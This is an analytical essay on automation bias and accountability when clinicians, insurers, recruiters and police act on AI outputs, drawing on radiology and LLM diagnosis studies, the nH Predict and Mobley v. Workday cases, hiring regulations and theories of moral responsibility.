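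Not every hospital can expect so few alerts. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined the second version of a model sold by Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, across 227,091 hospital stays. The model produced a great many warnings, most of them false alarms. A nurse who screens alerts can spare doctors some of the false alarms, but the screening takes the nurse's time.

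### What the radiologist's report leaves out

In radiology, a specialist runs the software or views its output, and the treating doctor acts on the specialist's written report. The report may not mention that software marked a spot on the scan. If it doesn't, a surgeon who reads "possible aneurysm" cannot tell whether the radiologist saw it unprompted, agreed with the software after a careful look, or had doubts and reported it anyway.

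In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without software that looks for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in blood vessels. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding by the software for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Another described a drawback of mentioning the software in a report: referring doctors become unsettled when they hear of such a finding, so radiologists have to justify disagreeing with it.

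The software made a false finding in half of the scans. Without assistance, the three least experienced radiologists rated 19 of 30 such places as certainly normal. When they saw the software's marks, they rated only 7 of 30 as certainly normal, and their recommendations for a further MRI scan rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced radiologists rated 19 of 30 as certainly normal both with and without the marks.

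The same software helped readers find real aneurysms. Across all nine radiologists, the share of aneurysms detected rose from 88% to 97%, and reading time fell by about 43 seconds per scan. Most of the gain came from the least experienced radiologists, who were also misled most often.

An older experiment found that experience gave less protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

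| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap overstates the harm somewhat, because correct suggestions presumably raised the figures in the middle column. Still, very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

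In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists received wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had put in the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the recommended treatment or follow-up to fit the AI. The treating doctor acts mainly on that recommendation. A doctor who notices that it doesn't fit the category in the same report has reason to call the radiologist, even without knowing anything about AI.

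*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that when trainees kept their rating but became more confident in it, the usual reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Some of the confidence in a radiologist's report may therefore come from the software, which would be harder to notice than a changed rating.

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined what happens when AI replaces the first radiologist. When the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that reading came from the AI rather than a person. Despite this better checking, final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8%) than with two people (85.0%), because the AI raised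 more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen.

### Physicians and language models

Radiologists can at least check an AI output against the scan. A language model such as ChatGPT can offer a complete diagnosis with reasons, which physicians have to compare with their own reading of the case.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Because their other three recommendations were sound, the drop on the three cases with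 errors was probably nearer 28 points.

All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training clearly did not make them immune, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so they might have done worse without it.

A reminder at the moment of decision did help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 trained physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations. It is unclear from the trial which of the two cues made the difference. People had also planted the errors, and other language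 models may catch planted errors more easily than the errors that language models tend to share.

Explanations have done less to help clinicians catch AI errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 American clinicians on cases of acute breathing failure, some with predictions from a deliberately biased model. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation and by 9.1 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays, so written explanations might work better, or might just be more persuasive.

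### When following the AI pays

In these experiments, researchers had the AI give wrong outputs in 30% to 50% of cases to study errors. The results show how much damage a wrong output does, but a hospital also needs to know how often outputs are wrong and what people gain from correct ones.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that correct AI feedback raised the accuracy of people reading X-rays by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. If the AI is right with probability *p*, the average change is 13.4*p* − 4.8(1 − *p*), which is positive whenever *p* is above about 26%. Students gained 13.0 points from correct feedback and lost 9.6 from incorrect feedback, so their break-even point is about 42%. Both thresholds assume that a gain on one image is worth as much as an equal loss on another, which is false if the AI's errors are missed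 cancers and its successes are minor fractures.

The strongest evidence for following AI comes from a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported its full results in *The Lancet*. In one group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images, and two read the highest-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

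Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the number of readings by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which are the best sign of what screening missed, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The Swedish radiologists could follow the software's sorting and still use their own judgement, because at least one of them read every image. Their software mainly determined how much human attention each mammogram received, whereas the software in the laboratory experiments gave readers an answer they could simply adopt.

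Less experienced doctors often have the most to gain from AI. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, found that AI raised the share of cancers detected by senior trainees from 55.4% to 64.1%, while consultants showed no significant improvement. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists changed their diagnosis in 128 of 500 cases after consulting the language model DeepSeek-R1, and 104 of the changes were correct.

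Doctors can also do worse by ignoring good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial with 50 physicians, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 barely changed the physicians' scores, although GPT-4 alone scored well above them.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

The radiologists who would follow up a finding they doubted have some reason to be cautious. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to imagine a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. When the abnormality was a brain bleed and no AI was involved, 56% sided with the patient. This rose to 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, which was not reliably different from the result without AI.

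Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 adults to judge doctors' treatment decisions. Participants judged a doctor more leniently for accepting an AI's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, participants showed no comparable leniency toward a doctor who rejected the advice.

In both experiments, the doctor had seen the AI's advice directly. Neither tested how jurors would judge an emergency physician who heard only "high risk" by phone, or a surgeon whose radiology report never mentioned the software. Some of Duke's physicians worried about being sued if they decided against treatment after a call and the patient turned out to have sepsis. Bernstein and colleagues' result suggests the worry was reasonable, though jurors may judge ignoring a nurse's call differently from ignoring a mark on a scan.

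### Insurers and nH Predict

Some people who act on medical AI outputs never meet the patient. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, owns naviHealth, which manages care after a hospital stay. The naviHealth program nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing home, by comparing the patient with records of earlier patients. Employees called care coordinators work with the estimate, and a company physician makes the formal decision to stop paying for the care.

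Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, wrote that managers had told coordinators to keep patients' stays within 3% of the program's estimate, and later within 1%. Former employees said staff who missed the target risked losing their jobs. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so a coordinator has almost no room to act on what she learns about the patient, however well she checks the estimate.

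Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his nursing home after 19 days, and his family paid for about a year of further care. The complaint also alleges that over 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and they probably had unusually strong cases, so this figure is not the program's error rate. But the reversals do suggest that nobody checked those cases carefully before denying them.

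UnitedHealth replied that it does not use nH Predict to decide on coverage. It said the program is a guide that helps care providers and families plan, and that its physicians apply the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Both accounts could be partly true, since a physician may formally apply Medicare's criteria to a file assembled by a coordinator who was trying to meet the target.

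A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had raised its denial rate for post-acute care from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The figures do not show how much the nH Predict algorithm contributed to the increase.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He let the families pursue breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told patients in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the contract claim depends on whether they did. The judge did not decide that question, and the case moved on to the exchange of evidence.

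### Can a clinician review the basis of a second-hand recommendation?

American law does expect some clinicians to be able to check what software tells them. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
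- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional.
- It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that he or she need not rely primarily on them.

The first condition excludes software that reads mammograms or brain scans, even if its results come with a clear explanation. For other software, the FDA's guidance on the fourth condition recommends describing the intended user, the data the software needs, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it has performed. The software should also show the clinician when information in the particular patient's case is missing or unusual.

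The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version generally required exempt software to offer a list of options. The new version allows a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA still considers urgent decisions a poor fit for the exemption, because the clinician has too little time to review the recommendation. Its 2022 guidance listed a sepsis alarm as an example of software the agency regulates.

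The change makes the fourth condition more important, because a doctor given one option can agree to it without the thought needed to choose among three.

The condition covers what the software makes available to a professional, but does not require that everyone who later acts on the recommendation receives the same material. A program could therefore meet it by giving a nurse a full explanation, even if she then phoned a doctor and passed on only the conclusion. The doctor could not independently review the basis of the recommendation unless the nurse also told the doctor the inputs, which data were missing and the program's reasons, or the doctor opened the program.

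At Duke, even in a perfect handover, the nurse could not have explained why a patient's risk score was high, because the model provides no rationale for high scores, according to Sendak and colleagues' information sheet for clinicians. Sendak and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because doctors routinely rely on laboratory tests whose workings they don't understand. The comparison is only partly fair, because doctors generally know how often a familiar test is wrong, while an emergency physician who took a call in the first weeks of Sepsis Watch may not have known what the program was.

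The physician could still examine the patient, which is a more independent check than reading the model's reasons. But an examination shows whether the patient looks septic now, while a red card is a forecast for the next few hours. One nurse complained that physicians saw stable vital signs and decided against treatment, when the program was meant to catch patients before those signs changed.

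## Who acts on AI outputs in hiring, and how well do they check them?

An emergency physician who doubts a sepsis warning can examine the patient. A hiring manager can interview everyone on a shortlist, but she learns nothing about the applicants left off it, including any the software wrongly rejected.

### From application to shortlist

Hiring at a large employer typically involves three groups. A vendor builds the screening software. Recruiters or other human resources (HR) staff are the system users, because they set up the software for a vacancy, run it and decide whom to put forward. The hiring manager, who chooses someone from their shortlist, is the output user. The vendor has neither role, although the design of its software affects every shortlist.

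Workday supplies HR software to more than 11,500 organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes three of its features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants recruiters might want to reconsider. According to Workday, each customer decides whether to switch these features on and how to configure them. Two employers with the same product may therefore screen applicants differently, and a hiring manager may not know which features her recruiters use.

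A recruiter can usually open any application, including those the AI ranked lowest. But with 400 applications and one afternoon, she will probably read only the top few dozen. The hiring manager has time to study the shortlist but may not have access to the other applications.

### The applicants the manager never sees

Suppose 400 people apply for a job. Half are under 40 and half are 40 or older, and 20 people in each half would do the job well. The employer can use either of two screening tools, each of which produces a shortlist of 20.

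| | Even-handed tool | Skewed tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Younger applicants shortlisted | 10, of whom 8 are good | 17, of whom 14 are good |
| Older applicants shortlisted | 10, of whom 8 are good | 3, of whom 2 are good |
| Share of the shortlist who are good | 80% | 80% |
| Good younger applicants rejected | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Good older applicants rejected | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The two shortlists look equally good to the manager. She can interview all 20 people and weed out the four unsuitable ones, but even perfect interviews won't reach the 18 good older applicants the skewed tool rejected. She might notice that only three people on the list are over 40, but unless she knows that half of the applicants were, she may conclude that few older people applied.

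There are 40 good applicants for 20 places on the shortlist, so some must be rejected. The skewed tool rejects different good applicants from the even-handed one, but no more of them. The manager could discover the difference in who is rejected only by comparing the shortlist with the full set of applications.

The employer is also unlikely to find out later that it rejected a good applicant, because that person goes to work for somebody else. A bad hire, by contrast, becomes obvious at work. The researchers in Dane County had a similar problem with people whom the judge did not release.

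Human screeners also reject good applicants without finding out, so an employer that abandons screening software still has this problem. In a field experiment by the economist Bo Cowgill, a technology company interviewed applicants whom a machine-learning model rated highly, whether or not human screeners would have chosen them. Those whom only the model would have chosen were about 14% more likely to pass their interviews and receive an offer.

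### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

Most employers say a person reviews applications before the company rejects anyone. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The paper's experiment tested whether human reviewers would correct an AI that favours one race.

The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States online to screen applicants for 16 occupations, 528 of whom provided usable data. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four applicants were about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Names and memberships of student and ethnic associations suggested that two of the four qualified applicants were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Participants did the first round alone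 and then saw recommendations that the researchers had designed to be even-handed, moderately biased or extremely biased. The moderate bias roughly matched what Wilson and colleagues had measured in real language models.

Participants had to choose three people, so those who avoided the unqualified applicant always ended up with two from one group and one from the other. These are the results for the eight better-paid occupations:

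| AI recommendations | Share favouring White applicants | Estimated chance that a participant chose mostly White applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Extremely biased towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Extremely biased against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

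Participants showed no significant racial preference without AI. When they used a moderately biased AI, they reproduced its bias almost exactly. They departed from the AI's bias only when it was extreme, and then only slightly.

The 90% figure can suggest a stronger preference than participants showed, because anyone who chose two White applicants and one Black applicant was counted as favouring White applicants. The four main applicants were also about equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing weaker applicants. The experiment shows that people easily adopt an AI's bias when little else separates the applicants, but not that they would choose a clearly worse applicant because an AI recommended one.

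Distrusting the AI only sometimes kept participants from being influenced by it. Even those who rated its recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to choose mostly White applicants for the better-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-White ones.

One possible remedy is an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link, for example, a racial group with high status. The University of Washington (2025) announced that bias dropped 13% among participants who took the test before screening applicants. In the paper, the order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons behind the 13% was significant, so employers should not rely on the test to fix a biased tool.

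The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with people who hire or lend for a living, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to do timed sums and to decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as inputs, while the "fair" models left them out. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

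Next, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in the two countries chose between these applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals followed the AI much less than Wilson and colleagues' participants did. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. They were no more likely to follow the fair version than the generic one, although the researchers had warned users of the generic version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

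This weak influence still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. The fair version removed that preference, while the generic version turned it into a preference for men and also led them to discriminate against Italians. Changing the model therefore did more than warning the people who used it, but the fair version did not reduce bias over nationality. It was also less accurate, at 84.5% for hiring compared with 91.3% for the generic version.

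Differences between the two experiments could explain why people followed the AI more in one than in the other. Wilson and colleagues gave participants nearly interchangeable applicants and little time, so a recommendation was an easy way to break ties. Gaudeul and colleagues used applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, and asked professionals to state their preferences before seeing any advice. A recruiter with hundreds of similar applications is probably closer to the situation Wilson and colleagues tested, while a manager comparing two finalists is closer to the one Gaudeul and colleagues tested.

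Participants in both experiments could see the applicants whom the AI had not favoured, so they had more information than a hiring manager who sees only a shortlist.

Thirteen of the professionals later gave interviews. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and they complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well. They also said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A warning to watch for bias may have little effect on someone who believes the employer wants to hire the candidates the tool recommends.

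### What happens when real employers use these tools

Overriding a score can make hiring worse. In a 2018 study of 15 companies, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li examined a job test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. After companies introduced the test, the people they hired stayed about 15% longer. Managers could overrule the ratings, but the more often they did so, the sooner their hires left. Any private information those managers had about applicants did not help them pick people who would stay.

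In a field experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025), a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated the interviews and made the hiring decisions in every group. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 17% more people still in the job after a month. Because the AI collected information and did not rank anyone, the recruiters still had material on the applicants they turned down.

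### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than any of the employers.

American laws against job discrimination mostly apply to employers, but they define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Mobley argues that Workday was the employers' agent. Judge Rita Lin let him pursue this theory in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She held that an outside company can be liable if an employer delegates to it a task employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether the company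 uses staff or software to do it.

Lin distinguished Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them, do take part, because they recommend some applicants and reject others.

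She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employers using the tool do not know. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that, without liability for agents, apparently nobody would be liable, because the vendor would not have made the hiring decision.

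Lin did, however, reject Mobley's argument that Workday is an employment agency, because he had not shown that it finds candidates for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination for lack of supporting facts. Only his claims of disparate impact remained, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group whether or not anyone intended it to.

In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday had objected that its tools could affect applicants differently at different employers, but Lin did not think this ruled out a joint claim, according to Law and the Workplace (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined.

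Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have read the law that way. The age claim survived, and Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Workday failed to get permission for an early appeal. In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law, even for applicants and jobs outside the state. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she let the plaintiffs argue that the software uses signs such as gaps in work history as a proxy for disability.

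The plaintiffs now want to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse, and to split the existing age group into individual cases. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone or whether Workday acted as an agent.

### How Workday divides the responsibility

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says it builds and tests the tools, while customers choose which ones to use, configure them and decide whom to reject. A spokesperson told ITPro that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" (*'The claims in the suit are false'*). Workday therefore argues that a court would have to decide separately for each job whether it was an agent.

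This is a fair description of an employer whose recruiters read the applications and treat the score as one consideration among several. It is less accurate if they open only the top-ranked applications, because the tool has then in effect rejected the rest. The division also limits what each employer can check. Mobley's case rests on a pattern of rejections across more than 100 applications, which an employer that rejected him once could not have seen. A vendor that serves thousands of employers is much better placed to look for it.

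Some evidence supports Workday. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. If the features did serious harm, the outcomes would probably differ. But the outcomes were "rejection or silence", which most applicants for most jobs get, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

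Workday also says there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored or ranked most of the 15,000 people. That may be right, but a rejected applicant has no obvious way to find out, because the applicant, like the hiring manager, sees only the end of the process.

### The Eightfold suit

A second lawsuit could give applicants more information. In January 2026, two job seekers brought *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* against another vendor that scores applicants for employers. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes the question as whether such scoring creates duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on consumer reports, and lists this theory among those that courts were still testing in October 2026.

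If the plaintiffs are right, employers would have to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, and applicants could dispute mistakes. An applicant can spot a wrong job title or a missing degree far more easily than a recruiter can. But she could not tell from her own report that the tool gives older people lower scores, so the discrimination claims would still be needed.

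### How employment rules describe the human role

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly, so a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

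Whether the law applies therefore depends on how people use the score. Since it covers screening as well as the final choice, an employer cannot avoid it just by leaving the hiring manager free to choose from a shortlist. But the law does not apply if the recruiter gives the score no more weight than, say, work experience. Outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score, and employers judge for themselves whether they are covered. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study, they found published audits from only 18 and could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law.

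The penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). But in December 2025, New York's state comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, take the opposite approach and cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates" a human one. They therefore apply even when a recruiter keeps her discretion. They also treat an outside company as the employer's agent if it performs a traditional hiring function, including through automated screening, which is close to Lin's reasoning in Mobley's case. The regulations make the employer and its agents answerable for the result, regardless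 of who ran the tool or made the decision, but do not set out what a human reviewer must do.

California's privacy agency adopted regulations in 2025 that apply to employers using automated tools for hiring, unless a human is sufficiently involved in the decision. To qualify, that person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Employers already using these tools must comply by January 2027.

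This test seems to assume that one person meets all three requirements. In the hiring chain, the recruiter may understand the score but lack the final say, which belongs to a manager who has never seen the score. An employer could claim that the recruiter meets the first requirement and the manager meets the third, but neither would be the reviewer the regulations describe. The manager is not involved with applicants the recruiter screens out, so for them the recruiter would have to meet all three requirements alone.

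Connecticut law depends less on who did what. According to Mills, employers there have been unable since October 2026 to cite their use of AI as a defense against a discrimination claim.

Colorado's law has been less settled. The legislature passed it in 2024, postponed it in 2025 until June 2026, and faced continued pressure to replace it. The original text is therefore more useful as an example of one way to draft such a law than as a guide to what Colorado employers must do today. It covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, including AI whose output merely assisted a person and could change the outcome. It gave developers and deployers separate duties, but did not distinguish between recruiters and managers within an employer.

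It offered rejected applicants more than New York's law does. An employer would have had to explain how the AI contributed to the rejection, let the applicant correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. That review would have put the application in front of a person, perhaps for the first time. But it would have helped only applicants who appealed, and the reviewer would have needed to read the application itself, not just the score that led to the rejection.

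## Who is responsible when each group relied on the other?

Suppose the man in the invented police case is innocent. The detective says she trusted the imaging unit because comparing faces is its job. The analyst says he only sent a possible match and expected her to investigate before she arrested anyone. Both are telling the truth, but the man has spent a night in a cell and wants to know whose fault it was.

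*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of "responsible", following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Causal responsibility means being one of the causes of what happened. Role responsibility is the set of tasks and duties that come with a job. The third is liability, and the fourth is moral responsibility, which makes it fair to blame someone. The analyst's email was a cause of the arrest, but so was the shop's camera, so causing harm is not enough for blame. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system cannot be morally responsible, because it cannot choose to act differently. If they are right, any blame belongs to people or institutions.

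### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. He thought that blaming whoever is at the top, or everyone together, distorts the idea of responsibility, and that it is better to look at what each person did.

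Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that a person is responsible for an outcome if her actions or omissions helped to cause it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Helping to cause the outcome only makes her a candidate for blame, and ignorance or compulsion can reduce that blame by degrees. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. A manager can be responsible for a particular mistake she did not foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

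Thompson rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If it excuses one person, it excuses all the others, and nobody is responsible. The analyst and the detective have a slightly different excuse, that someone else would catch the mistake, but it has the same weakness if both of them use it. Still, people in organisations have to rely on each other, and it would be unfair to blame an analyst whose force had promised him that detectives always look for corroboration. Relying on a colleague's check seems a good excuse only for someone who had good reason to think the colleague was making one.

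The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), a paper on machine learning which she co-wrote, combines her account with one by the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum" that can demand explanations and sometimes impose penalties. An organisation therefore has to settle who answers to whom, for what, and in which circumstances.

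The person responsible for explaining a mistake need not be the one at fault. A police force could require the head of the imaging unit to explain to the person arrested how a mistaken match happened, because she is best placed to find out. That person would then get an explanation even if nobody deserved much blame.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do. We normally hold people responsible only for what they know about and control. If someone burns down his house with an ordinary candle, it is his fault, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. A machine that keeps learning while in use can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted, so neither has enough control to be responsible.

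One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its programmers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. He considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but dismisses this because the program was meant for places that have no expert.

Decision-support AI can leave a responsibility gap even though a person makes the decision, because a handover can separate the knowledge from the control, as it did between the analyst and the detective. This gap is easier to close than the one Matthias describes, because it comes from how people divided the work. The analyst could have sent the whole list, and the detective could have asked for it, without either of them understanding how the program works.

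### The moral crumple zone

If responsibility is unclear, people may blame whoever was closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology, at the expense of a human operator who had limited control over it.

During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps and made the accident worse. They could not directly read the cooling water level in a crucial tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged equipment that started the trouble, yet headlines blamed human error.

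A person in a crumple zone may still have done something wrong. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) report in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that the safety driver was looking down, allegedly at her phone, and that the car first warned her 0.2 seconds before the impact. Elish adds that the car's original safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time, were disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The driver was at fault for not paying attention, but the company had set up a system that depended on her always doing so.

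Elish argues that crumple zones are more likely immediately after a well-publicised accident in which an operator seems to have had a chance to act. This did not happen with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The machine's operators could not have known about the fault except from patients who felt pain, and investigators had already blamed the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public.

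With two groups, it is less obvious who is closest. The analyst is closest to the software, but the detective is closest to the harm, and the public sees the arrest. Angela Lipps, for example, sued the detective who requested her arrest warrant, not the department that ran the search. But a detective who has weeks to look for an alibi has much more control than a reactor operator surrounded by alarms, so the crumple zone argument does not by itself excuse her.

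### Four answers

Many people would say the detective is responsible, because she could have declined to make the arrest. She had the last good chance to prevent the harm, and she knew she had seen only one face. If she is held responsible, she has a strong reason to look for corroboration, and the arrested man knows whom to ask.

But the power to say no is of little use to someone who can't tell when to use it. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) write in *Computer Says No* that "Responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making". They were writing about employees whose managers make them use software they cannot properly question. Saying no can also be risky, as in the experiment where mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for overruling an AI that turned out to be right. These objections are strong for a doctor who has five minutes to act on a phone call, but much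 weaker for a detective who could have checked a bank record.

Others would blame the analyst, since only he saw how blurred the picture was and how close the other scores were, and one more sentence in his email would have told the detective. But he knew nothing about the man's alibi and had no say in the arrest. Someone who watches a screen may not understand its output either. The nurses at Duke, for example, could not tell physicians why a patient's sepsis risk was high. And if analysts took the blame for every wrongful arrest, they would probably attach the same warning to every match, and detectives would soon stop reading it.

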